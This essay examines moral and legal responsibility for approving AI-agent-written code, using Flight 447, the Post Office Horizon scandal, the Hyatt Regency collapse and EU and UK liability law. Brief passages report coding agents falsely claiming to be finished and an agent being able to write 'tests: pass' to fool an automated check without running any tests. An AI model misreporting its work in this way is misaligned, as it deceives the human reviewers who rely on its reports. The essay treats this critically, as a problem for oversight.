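In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the crash of Flight 447, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. An Associated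 Press investigation had found that Airbus knew of problems with this type of tube from at least 2002, according to LatestLY's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) pointed out that the judgment contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions.

If the conviction stands, it will support Elish's reading of the accident. The conviction came almost seventeen years after the crash, and the investigation depended on flight recorders that searchers found on the ocean floor. A developer who approves a change leaves investigators much less evidence.

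### Blame for signing blind

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen, and who would have known better if he had read his medical journals. He meant well when he treated the baby, but he was at fault for not reading the journals earlier, which Smith calls a "benighting act". For a signer, the benighting act is the decision to sign without finding out what the software does.

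Some philosophers object that this only moves the problem back a step. The doctor may not have realised that skipping the journals was wrong, in which case blaming him depends on an even earlier failure, and so on. The objection is weaker for the pharmacy's developer. Unlike the doctor, who did not know he was missing anything, the developer knew that most of the 4,000 lines were unread and that the program handled prescriptions.

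If the developer's fault lies in deciding to approve a change without understanding it, a colleague who approved a harmless change just as carelessly is equally at fault, although only the developer has to answer to a patient. Many people find this hard to accept, but the two do seem to deserve the same blame. This view also explains why an organisation should worry about careless approvals that did no damage.

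Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that autonomous systems have created a responsibility gap. On this view, the pessimists who want to halt these systems and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap are both wrong to assume that it exists. Calling someone responsible can mean that an action reflects on their character, that others may ask them for their reasons, or that others are entitled to penalize them. A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. If the developer is usually careful, their approval may reveal little about their character, but they may still owe the patient an explanation.

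Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and finds too many responsible people rather than too few. Kiener proposes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that type. The model case is a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and drive on. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he took every care and could not have stopped in time. He took on the duty to guard against such harm by driving, before he could know whom he might hit.

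A signer can take on responsibility in advance in the same way. Someone who agrees to approve releases accepts a duty to guard against faulty ones, and so must answer for any that get through, even if they were not careless. Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this as real moral responsibility. Some hold that people answer only for what reflects their judgment, which excludes the lorry driver's accident. But a sign-off does reflect the signer's judgment, because judging releases is the signer's job, so a signer who approves unread code owes an explanation on either view.

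Being named as the approver does not guarantee enough time to do the job, though. A company can give somebody more approvals than anyone could handle, then blame that person when something goes wrong. The signer has still accepted a duty, but the arrangement also protects the company from blame.

### When it is reasonable to rely on others

If signing without understanding were always a fault, much of modern science would be at fault. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. The work was too large and too specialised for any of them to do alone, and individual authors could not have justified every number in it. Yet together they had excellent evidence for the result.

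Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that someone else does. A patient who trusts a competent doctor is more rational than one who overrules the doctor after an evening of reading about the illness. Similarly, a manager who can't program may do better to rely on a good engineer than to read the code themselves.

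This reasoning works only if someone actually has the evidence. For each part of the physics paper, some author had done the work and could defend it. When the pharmacy's developer relied on the tests, they may have assumed that a colleague had checked that the tests covered the drug warnings, while the colleague assumed that the developer would notice if they didn't. Even in a long chain of trust like that, everyone can have a clear conscience though nobody has the evidence.

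A signer therefore has to find out who or what checked the program, how reliable that checker is, and whether the check covered the dangers that matter here. The signer can do this without reading the program. The developer could have asked for a list of the safety warnings and the test for each one, and would have found the missing test within minutes. Hardwig was writing about trust between people, but people also sensibly rely on thermometers and scales because of how those instruments have performed. A signer can find out how a set of tests or an AI reviewer has performed, too. An agent's own statement that it has finished is a much weaker basis for trust, as Jarmak's trials showed.

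Reliance can also stop being reasonable. If the agent rewrites half the change after the tests have run, or a colleague mentions that the tests have been failing at random all week, the signer has lost the reason for trusting the tests and needs a new one.

### Authority without capacity

Even a conscientious signer can run out of hours. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe what happens when coding agents produce changes faster than people can understand them. Someone has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to set it in motion, its effects are binding or irreversible, and the organisation recognises them as the decision-maker, whether or not they understand it. Someone has capacity for a decision if, in the time available, they can work out what goes into it, what it does and how it could plausibly fail, well enough to take responsibility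 for it. Where *D* is a decision and *E* is any person or other entity, the definition of a responsibility vacuum is:

Vacuum(*D*) ⇔ Occurred(*D*) ∧ ∀*E*: ¬(Authority(*E*, *D*) ∧ Capacity(*E*, *D*))

A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. The usual symptom is what Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review, in which the reviewer still approves or rejects changes but the choice no longer depends on understanding them. The two can occur separately. A reviewer who has time to read a short change but approves it without opening it is performing ritual review, but there is no vacuum, because that reviewer had the capacity to understand the change.

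An example with invented numbers shows how a responsibility vacuum arises. Suppose a team's agents produce 60 changes a day, and the signer needs 40 minutes to understand each one and has six hours a day for reviewing. The signer can understand only nine changes a day (360 minutes / 40). A signer who approves all 60 has approved 51 without understanding them.

That is the best the signer can do. If they divide the time equally, each change gets six minutes, and they may understand none of the 60. If better tools cut the time needed to understand a change to 20 minutes, the signer could understand 18 and would approve the other 42 blind. If the agents then doubled their output to 120 changes, the signer would approve 102 blind. This is why Romanchuk and Bondar think that better tools and training only postpone the problem, as long as one person has to approve each change.

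They also argue that adding automated checks can make the problem worse. A green tick takes a second to read and the code takes much longer, so a busy reviewer with more ticks will read less code. After a failure, the reviewer points to the checks, which may rest on the agent's own report. In one of their examples, a program accepts any output containing the words "tests: pass", which an agent can write without running a test.

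The paper contains schematic examples but no field data. Romanchuk and Bondar say that their conclusion follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical confirmation. That is true of the arithmetic, but they do need evidence for their claim that understanding collapses suddenly once the workload passes some threshold, since it might just as well decline gradually. No one has shown that reviewers with more checks read less, either. They might use the checks to decide which nine changes to read.

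The definition of capacity also assumes too much. Under it, seeing that the tests passed does not count as verification, however good the tests are, so a signer with excellent reasons to trust them is treated the same as one who never asked what they cover. Hardwig would object to that. And even when nobody understood a decision, somebody may be responsible for it because they arranged things so that nobody could understand it.

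### The signer, the manager and the organisation

The pharmacy's developer did not have to understand all 4,000 lines, but had to know what they were relying on and tell the manager if it was not enough. They could have said in ten seconds, "I have read three files, the tests pass, and I don't know whether they cover the drug warnings." If the manager had still released the change, the manager would have done so knowing the risk. Because the developer approved it without saying anything, the manager could assume that someone had checked.

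A manager who sends one person 60 changes a day meets the conditions for blame more clearly than the signer does. The manager controls the workload and could see from a short calculation that it is impossible. It is no defence that nobody could tell in advance which of the 51 unread changes would do harm. Sharing the blame doesn't necessarily reduce it, since two people who steal something together are each guilty of the whole theft.

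The signer can't solve the problem by working harder, so the organisation has to choose. Romanchuk and Bondar see three options. The organisation can produce fewer changes, giving up some of the benefit it wanted from the agents. It can make a named person responsible for the results of a whole batch or system, and that person accepts some risk from the parts nobody read. Or it can let the software release its own changes, with the organisation itself answering for the consequences. If it does none of these and keeps collecting individual approvals, it is choosing to leave the burden on its signers.

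Holding the organisation accountable does not satisfy everyone. The Flight 447 case was against the two companies, not individuals, and each company received the maximum fine of €225,000. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died in the crash, told reporters after the verdict that he still wanted to see the executives of the time in prison, according to LatestLY.

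## Who is legally liable when approved software fails?

The fines in the Flight 447 case punished Air France and Airbus, but a fine goes to the state, and compensating the families is a separate legal matter. When approved software fails, it can raise four legal questions: whether anyone must compensate the victim, whether the supplier or its customer bears that cost, whether anyone should be criminally punished, and who must prove what in each dispute. The pharmacy chain whose program lost its drug warning may have to pay the patient even if nobody there was careless, while the developer who approved the change without reading it may owe her nothing and have committed no crime.

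### Compensation for the patient

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without showing fault. It expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter commercial use from 9 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December", which some law firms' guides still use.) Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which does not mention software. The date may be hard to apply to a program that changes every week. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules.

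Suppose the chain wrote its prescription program itself and first used it in 2027. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so the patient can claim from the chain. She has to prove that the program was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. If the product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, the court must take into account its failure to do so. The chain cannot reduce what it owes her by arguing that her doctor should also have noticed the combination, or by relying on a disclaimer in its terms.

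The directive makes manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain liable, but not the developer. National negligence law may still allow a claim against the developer, but the patient has little reason to sue an employee when the employer has more money.

This claim does not depend on how carefully the developer worked. The chain would owe the same amount if the developer had spent a week reading all 4,000 lines and still missed the deleted warning. A complete set of test results would not excuse the chain either. Compensation depends on the software itself, and how it was written and checked matters only as evidence about it.

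A manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The chain cannot use this defence, because a competent reader with enough time would have found the missing warning. A company whose trained network misreads a scan has a better argument, since no scientist could have found the fault by studying the weights. The patient could reply that testing the network on a wider set of scans would have exposed it. The directive does not settle which argument would win, and member states may restrict the defence. Hungary has limited it for medicines, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

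### When the maker cannot produce the record

The patient cannot see the chain's code or its approval log, but Article 9 of the directive gives her a way to get access to them. She first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A hospital letter naming the two drugs, together with an old label from the same pharmacy that carried the warning, might be enough. The court must then order the chain to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and can take measures to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the chain to present the evidence, which may include 4,000 lines of code, in an easily understandable form.

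Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the patient but gives her several presumptions, all of which the chain may rebut:

1. The court presumes a defect if the chain fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the patient shows that the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
2. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typical of that defect.
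3. If proof is still excessively difficult for her after disclosure, in particular because the technology is complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.

If the chain has a record of the change and hands it over, the record will show that the agent deleted the warning, so she won't need the court to presume that the program was defective. Withholding the record is a poor strategy, at least if the court learns that it exists, because the court will then presume the defect.

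The case is harder if the chain never kept a record. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, which excludes a record that nobody made. The chain may still have to do some reconstruction. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, which describes the German draft, says a court could order the defendant to disclose evidence such as design records, testing materials and monitoring data, and to create documents by compiling information it already has. But nobody can compile the reasoning of an agent whose working session has disappeared. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases and show that a defect was likely. If she did, the chain would have nothing with which to rebut the presumption.

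So a missing record can count against the maker, but less directly than a withheld one. Recording as little as possible would still be risky. A maker might be tempted to do it because a full history could contain the developer's message that they had read only three files, but it would also lose the evidence that would clear it when its program had nothing to do with the harm. The maker cannot control which kind of claim comes next. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises makers of medical products to preserve evidence about safety, performance and decision-making and keep it easy to retrieve.

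An EU directive takes effect between private parties mainly through national laws, and many of these are late. Eversheds Sutherland reported in early November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, while 13 member states, including France and Spain, had shown no significant progress. That count omits Germany, which published its act on 27 October. Matheson wrote on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated that it would be on time. The laws will also differ somewhat. For example, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for the presumption in difficult cases, which should make it easier for claimants there to obtain.

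Germany's parliament went further on disclosure than the government had proposed, extending disclosure orders to third parties such as suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The vendor of a coding agent might therefore have to produce the agent's logs in a case between a patient and a pharmacy. If a third party fails to disclose, the court will not presume a defect, but it can impose penalties. The act also lets a court-appointed expert examine source code or training data to assess the need for secrecy, while the other side has access only through its lawyers. Courts can therefore obtain material that a company keeps secret, but disclosure does not make a network's weights readable.

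The directive does not bind the UK, apart from Northern Ireland. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the UK's Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products there too, and it expects to publish its final report in late 2027. In the EU, the European Commission withdrew a proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025, which leaves liability for AI outside the product rules largely to national law (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

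### The loss between supplier and customer

The directive protects only natural persons, and only against death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes, and data that they use even partly for those purposes. If the pharmacy's program had harmed no patients but ordered €2 million of the wrong medicines, the chain could not use the directive to recover the money and would have to look to its contracts.

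If the pharmacy chain pays the patient and wants the vendor of the coding agent to share the cost, the directive lets it seek a contribution, provided the vendor is liable for the same damage. The vendor would probably argue that it had only supplied a tool and that the pharmacy chain had made the product. The directive covers makers of defective components, but it is unclear whether a vendor becomes one when its agent writes part of a customer's program. The ban on disclaimers protects only the injured person, so the two companies can still agree in advance who will bear a loss, within the limits of national law.

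*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently, coded the clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. They found the same basic exchange throughout, in which users get rights in the code and become responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI's terms, for example, state that users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". Under GitHub's terms for Copilot, users must ensure that its suggestions do not break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

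The vendors differ more in how they limit their own losses. Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them, which means covering their losses from certain claims. JetBrains requires this for claims about a user's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over its output, but not if they turned off or ignored the relevant safety features. A customer relying on that protection would need a record of which features were on.

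Treude mainly criticizes the terms for treating delegation as if it were use. Someone who accepts one suggested line has the same responsibility for the result as someone who lets an agent rewrite a program overnight. That was sensible when the tool completed lines that the user was already looking at. But the terms now rely on users to check far more than many of them can, and most users see them only when they open an account.

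Other research points the same way. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of generative AI services, found that all the terms it examined made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the requirements. None explained how users could control what they were responsible for. Farrag and Saber quote a clause in Cursor's terms of August 2026 that allows a feature to execute code "without manual review or confirmation". They find no contradiction with the user's duty to evaluate suggestions, because on an ordinary reading of contracts a party remains responsible for a task after delegating it, even to the other party's software. (How far these terms match the records that the tools keep is a separate problem.)

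A large customer may negotiate better terms than the published ones, and a court may refuse to enforce an unfair clause against a consumer. Treude studied neither private contracts nor court decisions. But a small company that clicked "accept" will probably pay for the failure of code it did not write and recover almost nothing from the vendor.

### Who can be punished

Most countries have no general law that makes it a crime to approve software unread. If someone dies, a prosecutor may try to prove gross negligence manslaughter, which requires much more than an ordinary mistake. A licensed engineer may also face professional discipline. Two statutes go further and make a named individual personally liable, and neither requires that person to have read the software.

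The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. The person in the driving seat is largely immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, which reverses the arrangement Elish described, where blame falls on the nearest human. Regulators need to know what the company knows about safety, so section 15 requires the company to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it has to provide. Sections 24 to 27 make it an offence to give false or misleading safety information or to withhold safety information, with an aggravated offence if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The nominated individual can be prosecuted along with the company, but has a defence if they prove they took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the offence.

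A nominated individual who cannot program could do the job lawfully, but would have to know how the company collects reports of dangerous behaviour, who decides which reports go to the regulator, and whether anybody checks those decisions. The crime is misinforming the regulator, so a company that truthfully reports a serious fault does not commit it. The government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet decided how much diligence is enough.

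Congress passed Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose executives said they had not known what was in the accounts. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement and its financial statements fairly present the company's condition.

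They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. They must have designed these controls so that important information reaches them, evaluated within the previous 90 days whether the controls work, and reported their conclusions. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by managers or by staff with an important role in the controls.

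Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require a chief executive to check millions of transactions, which nobody running a large company could do. The signing officer vouches for the financial report only as far as their knowledge goes, but vouches much more firmly for the controls behind it. An ordinary software approval does not make this distinction. Section 302 also prevents the officer from claiming that someone else was responsible for the controls.

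Section 906 of the same act sets the criminal penalties for officers who certify a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements. A prosecutor has to prove that knowledge, whereas the British act leaves it to the accused to prove diligence. The difference matters for someone who signs without being able to check what they are approving. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried for false certification under the act. His defence was that the company's five former finance chiefs, all of whom had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, had deceived him. Four years later, despite the acquittal, a judge in Alabama ordered Scrushy to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion over the same fraud.

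The EU's AI Act looks like a more obvious source of duties for people who approve software, since it requires human oversight of some AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that gave one reviewer 60 changes a day would find it hard to claim that it had provided enough support.

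But these articles will seldom apply to the approval of code. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has a purpose on a list that includes choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit and controlling critical infrastructure. Writing software is not on the list. If a coding agent builds a program that uses AI to rank job applicants, the finished program is high-risk, but the agent that wrote it normally isn't. Recruiters' use of the program must then have proper oversight, but the oversight rules don't cover the developer who approved its code. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the duties will fall on the provider and the organisation that uses the system, so an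 individual overseer will not be fined under the Act for a poor decision.

### Who must prove what

Around 2000, Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced a computerised accounting system called Horizon in its branches. ICL, a company later taken over by Fujitsu, had designed it. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as independent businesses, had to use it. The system began to show shortfalls in their accounts, some of which grew from hundreds of pounds to tens of thousands within months. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable, blamed any shortfall on the subpostmaster's mistakes or dishonesty, and demanded payment. Many subpostmasters paid with their own money. Some went bankrupt, and others went to prison after the Post Office itself prosecuted them.

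The Post Office's case against subpostmasters relied partly on their signatures. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, a subpostmaster had to complete a Branch Trading Statement on Horizon. *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes this process in ruling on a claim against the Post Office by about 550 people, most of them subpostmasters. Horizon offered no way to mark an item as disputed. To move on to the next period, the subpostmaster had to accept the figure on the screen and either make up the difference or choose to "settle centrally", which the Post Office treated as admitting a debt. A subpostmaster who disagreed could telephone a helpline, but this did not change the statement, so one that included £3,000 of disputed items looked the same as one the subpostmaster fully agreed with.

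Subpostmasters could not investigate Horizon's figures. They had been able to trace an error under the old paper system, but Horizon showed them a shortfall at the end of the period without enough information to find the day or product that had caused it. Alan Bates, who had experience with computers, realised this in 2000 when he tried to trace his first unexplained shortfall. The Post Office eventually wrote off the shortfall without finding its cause.

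An earlier case had shown how dangerous such a signature could be. In 2007 the Post Office won a case against Lee Castleton, who had run a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,800. Castleton, who represented himself, admitted signing off the accounts but said that Horizon had produced a loss that did not exist. A Fujitsu specialist testified that she had found no evidence of a problem. The judge allowed evidence that a few other subpostmasters had complained, but not the details of their complaints, and wrote that "the conclusion is inescapable that the Horizon system was working properly".

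The Post Office relied on this decision before Fraser. It argued that subpostmasters were legally its agents, and that an agent who submits an account is bound by it unless the agent proves a mistake. Fraser rejected the argument for any period in which the subpostmaster had reported a shortfall or disputed item to the helpline. The contract required subpostmasters to submit accounts in the form the Post Office prescribed, which included amounts they disputed, so their statements were not accounts they had agreed to. Fraser added that a reasonable and diligent subpostmaster could not prove the cause of an unexplained shortfall with the information Horizon provided. He also found that even if the statements had been settled accounts, it would be unconscionable not to reopen them.

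Some signatures on unreadable accounts still count under the ruling, because it depends on the contract and on the call to the helpline. A subpostmaster who had signed without objecting would have had a weaker case. Subpostmasters did not have to use any special words to object. One claimant, Pamela Stubbs, had phoned many times about a shortfall before the helpline asked whether she wanted to report it as "a dispute", which she thought she had been doing all along. For other signers, the lesson is that an objection should go into a record that the other side cannot later deny. Ideally, the approval itself would have room for one.

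Fraser left open whether Horizon was faulty. The High Court of Justice answered that question in December 2019, in a second judgment that included an appendix of bugs, errors and defects. According to Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters had reportedly been convicted between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Just over 100 won appeals, and the remaining convictions stood until an Act of Parliament quashed them on 24 May 2024.

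In the criminal courts, a presumption that computers were working correctly had made the subpostmasters' position worse. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) traces the rule's history. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so. Courts in England and Wales have applied the presumption since 2000. If the defence shows that a computer may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

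That demand is hard for the defence to meet. The evidence needed to raise a doubt is usually inside the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, and the party relying on the system is the one that can inspect it. A subpostmaster could tell the jury that the figures made no sense, but could not say which line of code was wrong. One of the claimants before Fraser had been suspended and then interviewed about his accounts. He tried to explain a lottery correction of £1,092, but the interviewer did not believe him. The Post Office's records supported him, but neither he nor the interviewer had them in the room.

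The same presumption could affect a developer who approves software. Suppose a company's log shows that the developer opened a change for 40 seconds before approving it, but the developer insists that they read it for an hour in another program. An English criminal court would begin by presuming that the log was correct. The developer would have to find a reason to doubt it, perhaps after losing their job and their access to the company's computers.

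Under the EU's directive, a company that withholds its records faces a presumption that its product was defective, whereas the English rule let the Post Office benefit from a presumption that its system worked. The two rules apply to different kinds of case, though. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped most subpostmasters recover money that the Post Office wrongly claimed from them because of Horizon's errors.

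In January 2025, the British government asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested that a reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It also wanted to exclude breathalyser readings. Computer evidence appears in many trials, including those for rape and fraud, and the government warned that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could delay cases. This concern is fair for a phone that stores messages, but much less persuasive for an accounting system whose figures are the only evidence that money is missing.

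BCS, the professional institute for computing, told the government that the presumption was increasingly unfit for purpose, according to Computer Weekly. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer and longtime campaigner on the subject, asked for a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts would keep up to date. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. Its official page still includes a promise to summarise the responses "in due course", and now has a note that the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026 published the page.

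Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, and forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a reasonable likelihood that it too had caused shortfalls. No Capture conviction had been overturned when the House of Lords debated the issue in early 2026, as Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*. The government wanted the 29 cases to go through the normal appeals process. James Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, objected that nobody could expect them to have kept their documents for more than 25 years.

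## Why must licensed engineers understand what they seal?

Subpostmasters signed accounts they could not check because Horizon gave them no other way to continue trading. By contrast, professional engineers in the United States may not seal a design unless they can vouch for it. State boards license these engineers, and each has a personal seal, a stamp with their name on it. Cities usually require a seal on the plans before allowing anyone to build a bridge or a hotel. In Missouri, engineers are personally responsible for the contents of every document they seal (Missouri Revised Statutes, *Personal seal, how used, effect of*, 2005).

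The engineer must also have been in responsible charge of the work, which the model law of NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, defines as direct control and personal supervision. NSPE, the National Society of Professional Engineers, interprets this to mean that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and either make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design is not enough. By this standard, a developer who first sees a coding agent's change after it is finished would not be entitled to seal it, even after reading every line.

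### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals described how no one who might have stopped the design did so.

The walkways crossed the hotel's atrium at the second and fourth floors, one directly above the other. In the original design, six steel rods hung from the roof and ran down through both. Each walkway had its own connections to the rods, so the fourth-floor connections carried only the fourth-floor walkway. Havens, the steelwork company, had trouble fabricating this design and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one. The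 fourth-floor connections then had to carry both walkways, which doubled their load.

*Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) is the report on the collapse by the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory. According to the court, the bureau found that the connections as first designed had 60% of the strength that the building code required, and that the connections as built had 31%. One would expect a drop of about half after the load doubled.

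Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E., had sealed the structural drawings. His employee Daniel Duncan ran the project. Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections, a common arrangement. But his drawings showed the connections as if they were already designed, and left out loads that Havens would have needed to design them. Havens assumed the design was finished. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) concludes that either side could have designed the connections, and that neither did because the drawings were ambiguous.

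Duncan had several later chances to find the fault. A technician at G.C.E. asked about the change to two rods, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". When an architect asked whether the new arrangement was sound, Duncan said it was, without having made the necessary calculations. He later testified that he had made one of them, but the firm's records did not contain it. The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of such connections on the fabricator's drawings, but nobody made that check.

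Then the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but reported that they had checked the walkways and found them satisfactory. About a year after the hotel was finished, the fourth-floor connections failed.

Missouri's licensing board began disciplinary proceedings in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, a state commission found both engineers guilty of gross negligence, which it defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. The court upheld the revocations in 1988, but reversed one finding of misconduct against Gillum because the board's complaint had not alleged it.

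Gillum argued that he had no authority over Havens's employees and so could not answer for their drawings. The court rejected this argument. State law at the time made an engineer who sealed any plans responsible for the whole engineering project, unless they attached a signed statement of what the seal did not cover. Gillum had attached none. The custom of leaving connections to the fabricator could not override the statute. An engineer could delegate the work but would still be responsible for it.

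The court also held that the engineers would have been subject to discipline even if the walkways had never fallen, because discipline exists to protect the public. A licensing board can therefore punish a careless signer even when no damage results.

The Hyatt case shows that somebody has to do the calculation, but it is weaker evidence that this must be the person who seals the drawings. The commission blamed Gillum for neither reviewing the critical drawing himself nor making sure that someone else had. If a colleague had checked the connections properly, the walkways would probably have held, even if Gillum had understood the connections no better.

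A later Missouri case was more lenient about supervision. A builder fell out with its architect and hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish the plans. Bird had not supervised the architect, but he reviewed the drawings, made structural and drainage calculations, changed the roof structure and sealed every page. The board suspended his licence for three years. The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed the decision in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008), holding that the duty to supervise applied to unlicensed subordinates and that an engineer could seal another licensed professional's work without having supervised it. A coding agent has no licence, so software teams that borrowed Missouri's rule would have to treat it as an unlicensed subordinate.

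### Sealing what a computer has drawn

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular cases. In Case 86-2, it considered the chief engineer of a large firm who sealed plans that others had prepared. He helped set the concept and design requirements and answered technical questions, but the firm had so many projects that he found it impossible to check each design in detail. He trusted the people he had hired. The board read the code's phrase "direction and control" literally and concluded that it was unethical for him to seal the plans.

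Many engineers objected because their own firms worked in the same way. NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6) then relaxed the standard. The board wrote that the code must not impose an impossible standard. An engineer could seal plans prepared by others after checking and reviewing them "in some detail". The board called this a clarification rather than a reversal, but did not explain whether the chief engineer, who had no time for detailed checks, would meet the relaxed standard.

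In Case 90-6, one engineer sealed drawings he had made with a computer-aided design system, and another sealed drawings that people under his direction had made with one. The board approved of both, provided the engineer was competent, reviewed the work carefully and took full responsibility for it. But it warned that an engineer whose system had worked well before might be tempted to adopt a solution that he "neither prepared nor fully understands." Robert Martin's confidence in his tests was similar to such an engineer's confidence in the system.

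NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-02, concerns an environmental engineer, Engineer A, who is preparing a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure for the same client. Engineer A is technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review their drafts has retired. Engineer A uses AI for both jobs, including a drafting tool that is new to them.

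Engineer A compares the key facts in the report with journal articles, searches the web for copied phrases, and seals the report as a draft. Engineer A gives the plans only a cursory review and makes some adjustments to suit the site. The client is satisfied with the report but notices that it reads as if two people had written it. The client also finds misaligned dimensions in the plans and notices that they lack safety features required by local regulations.

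The board approved of how Engineer A had checked the report, comparing it to reviewing an intern's draft. It still found the use of AI only partly ethical, because Engineer A had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had left out technical citations. The board did not consider using AI for the plans wrong in itself, but it found that sealing them after so little checking was unethical because Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge. The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. In the discussion, the board treats AI's large role as a reason to tell the client, but in the conclusion it finds no obligation to do so unless the contract requires it.

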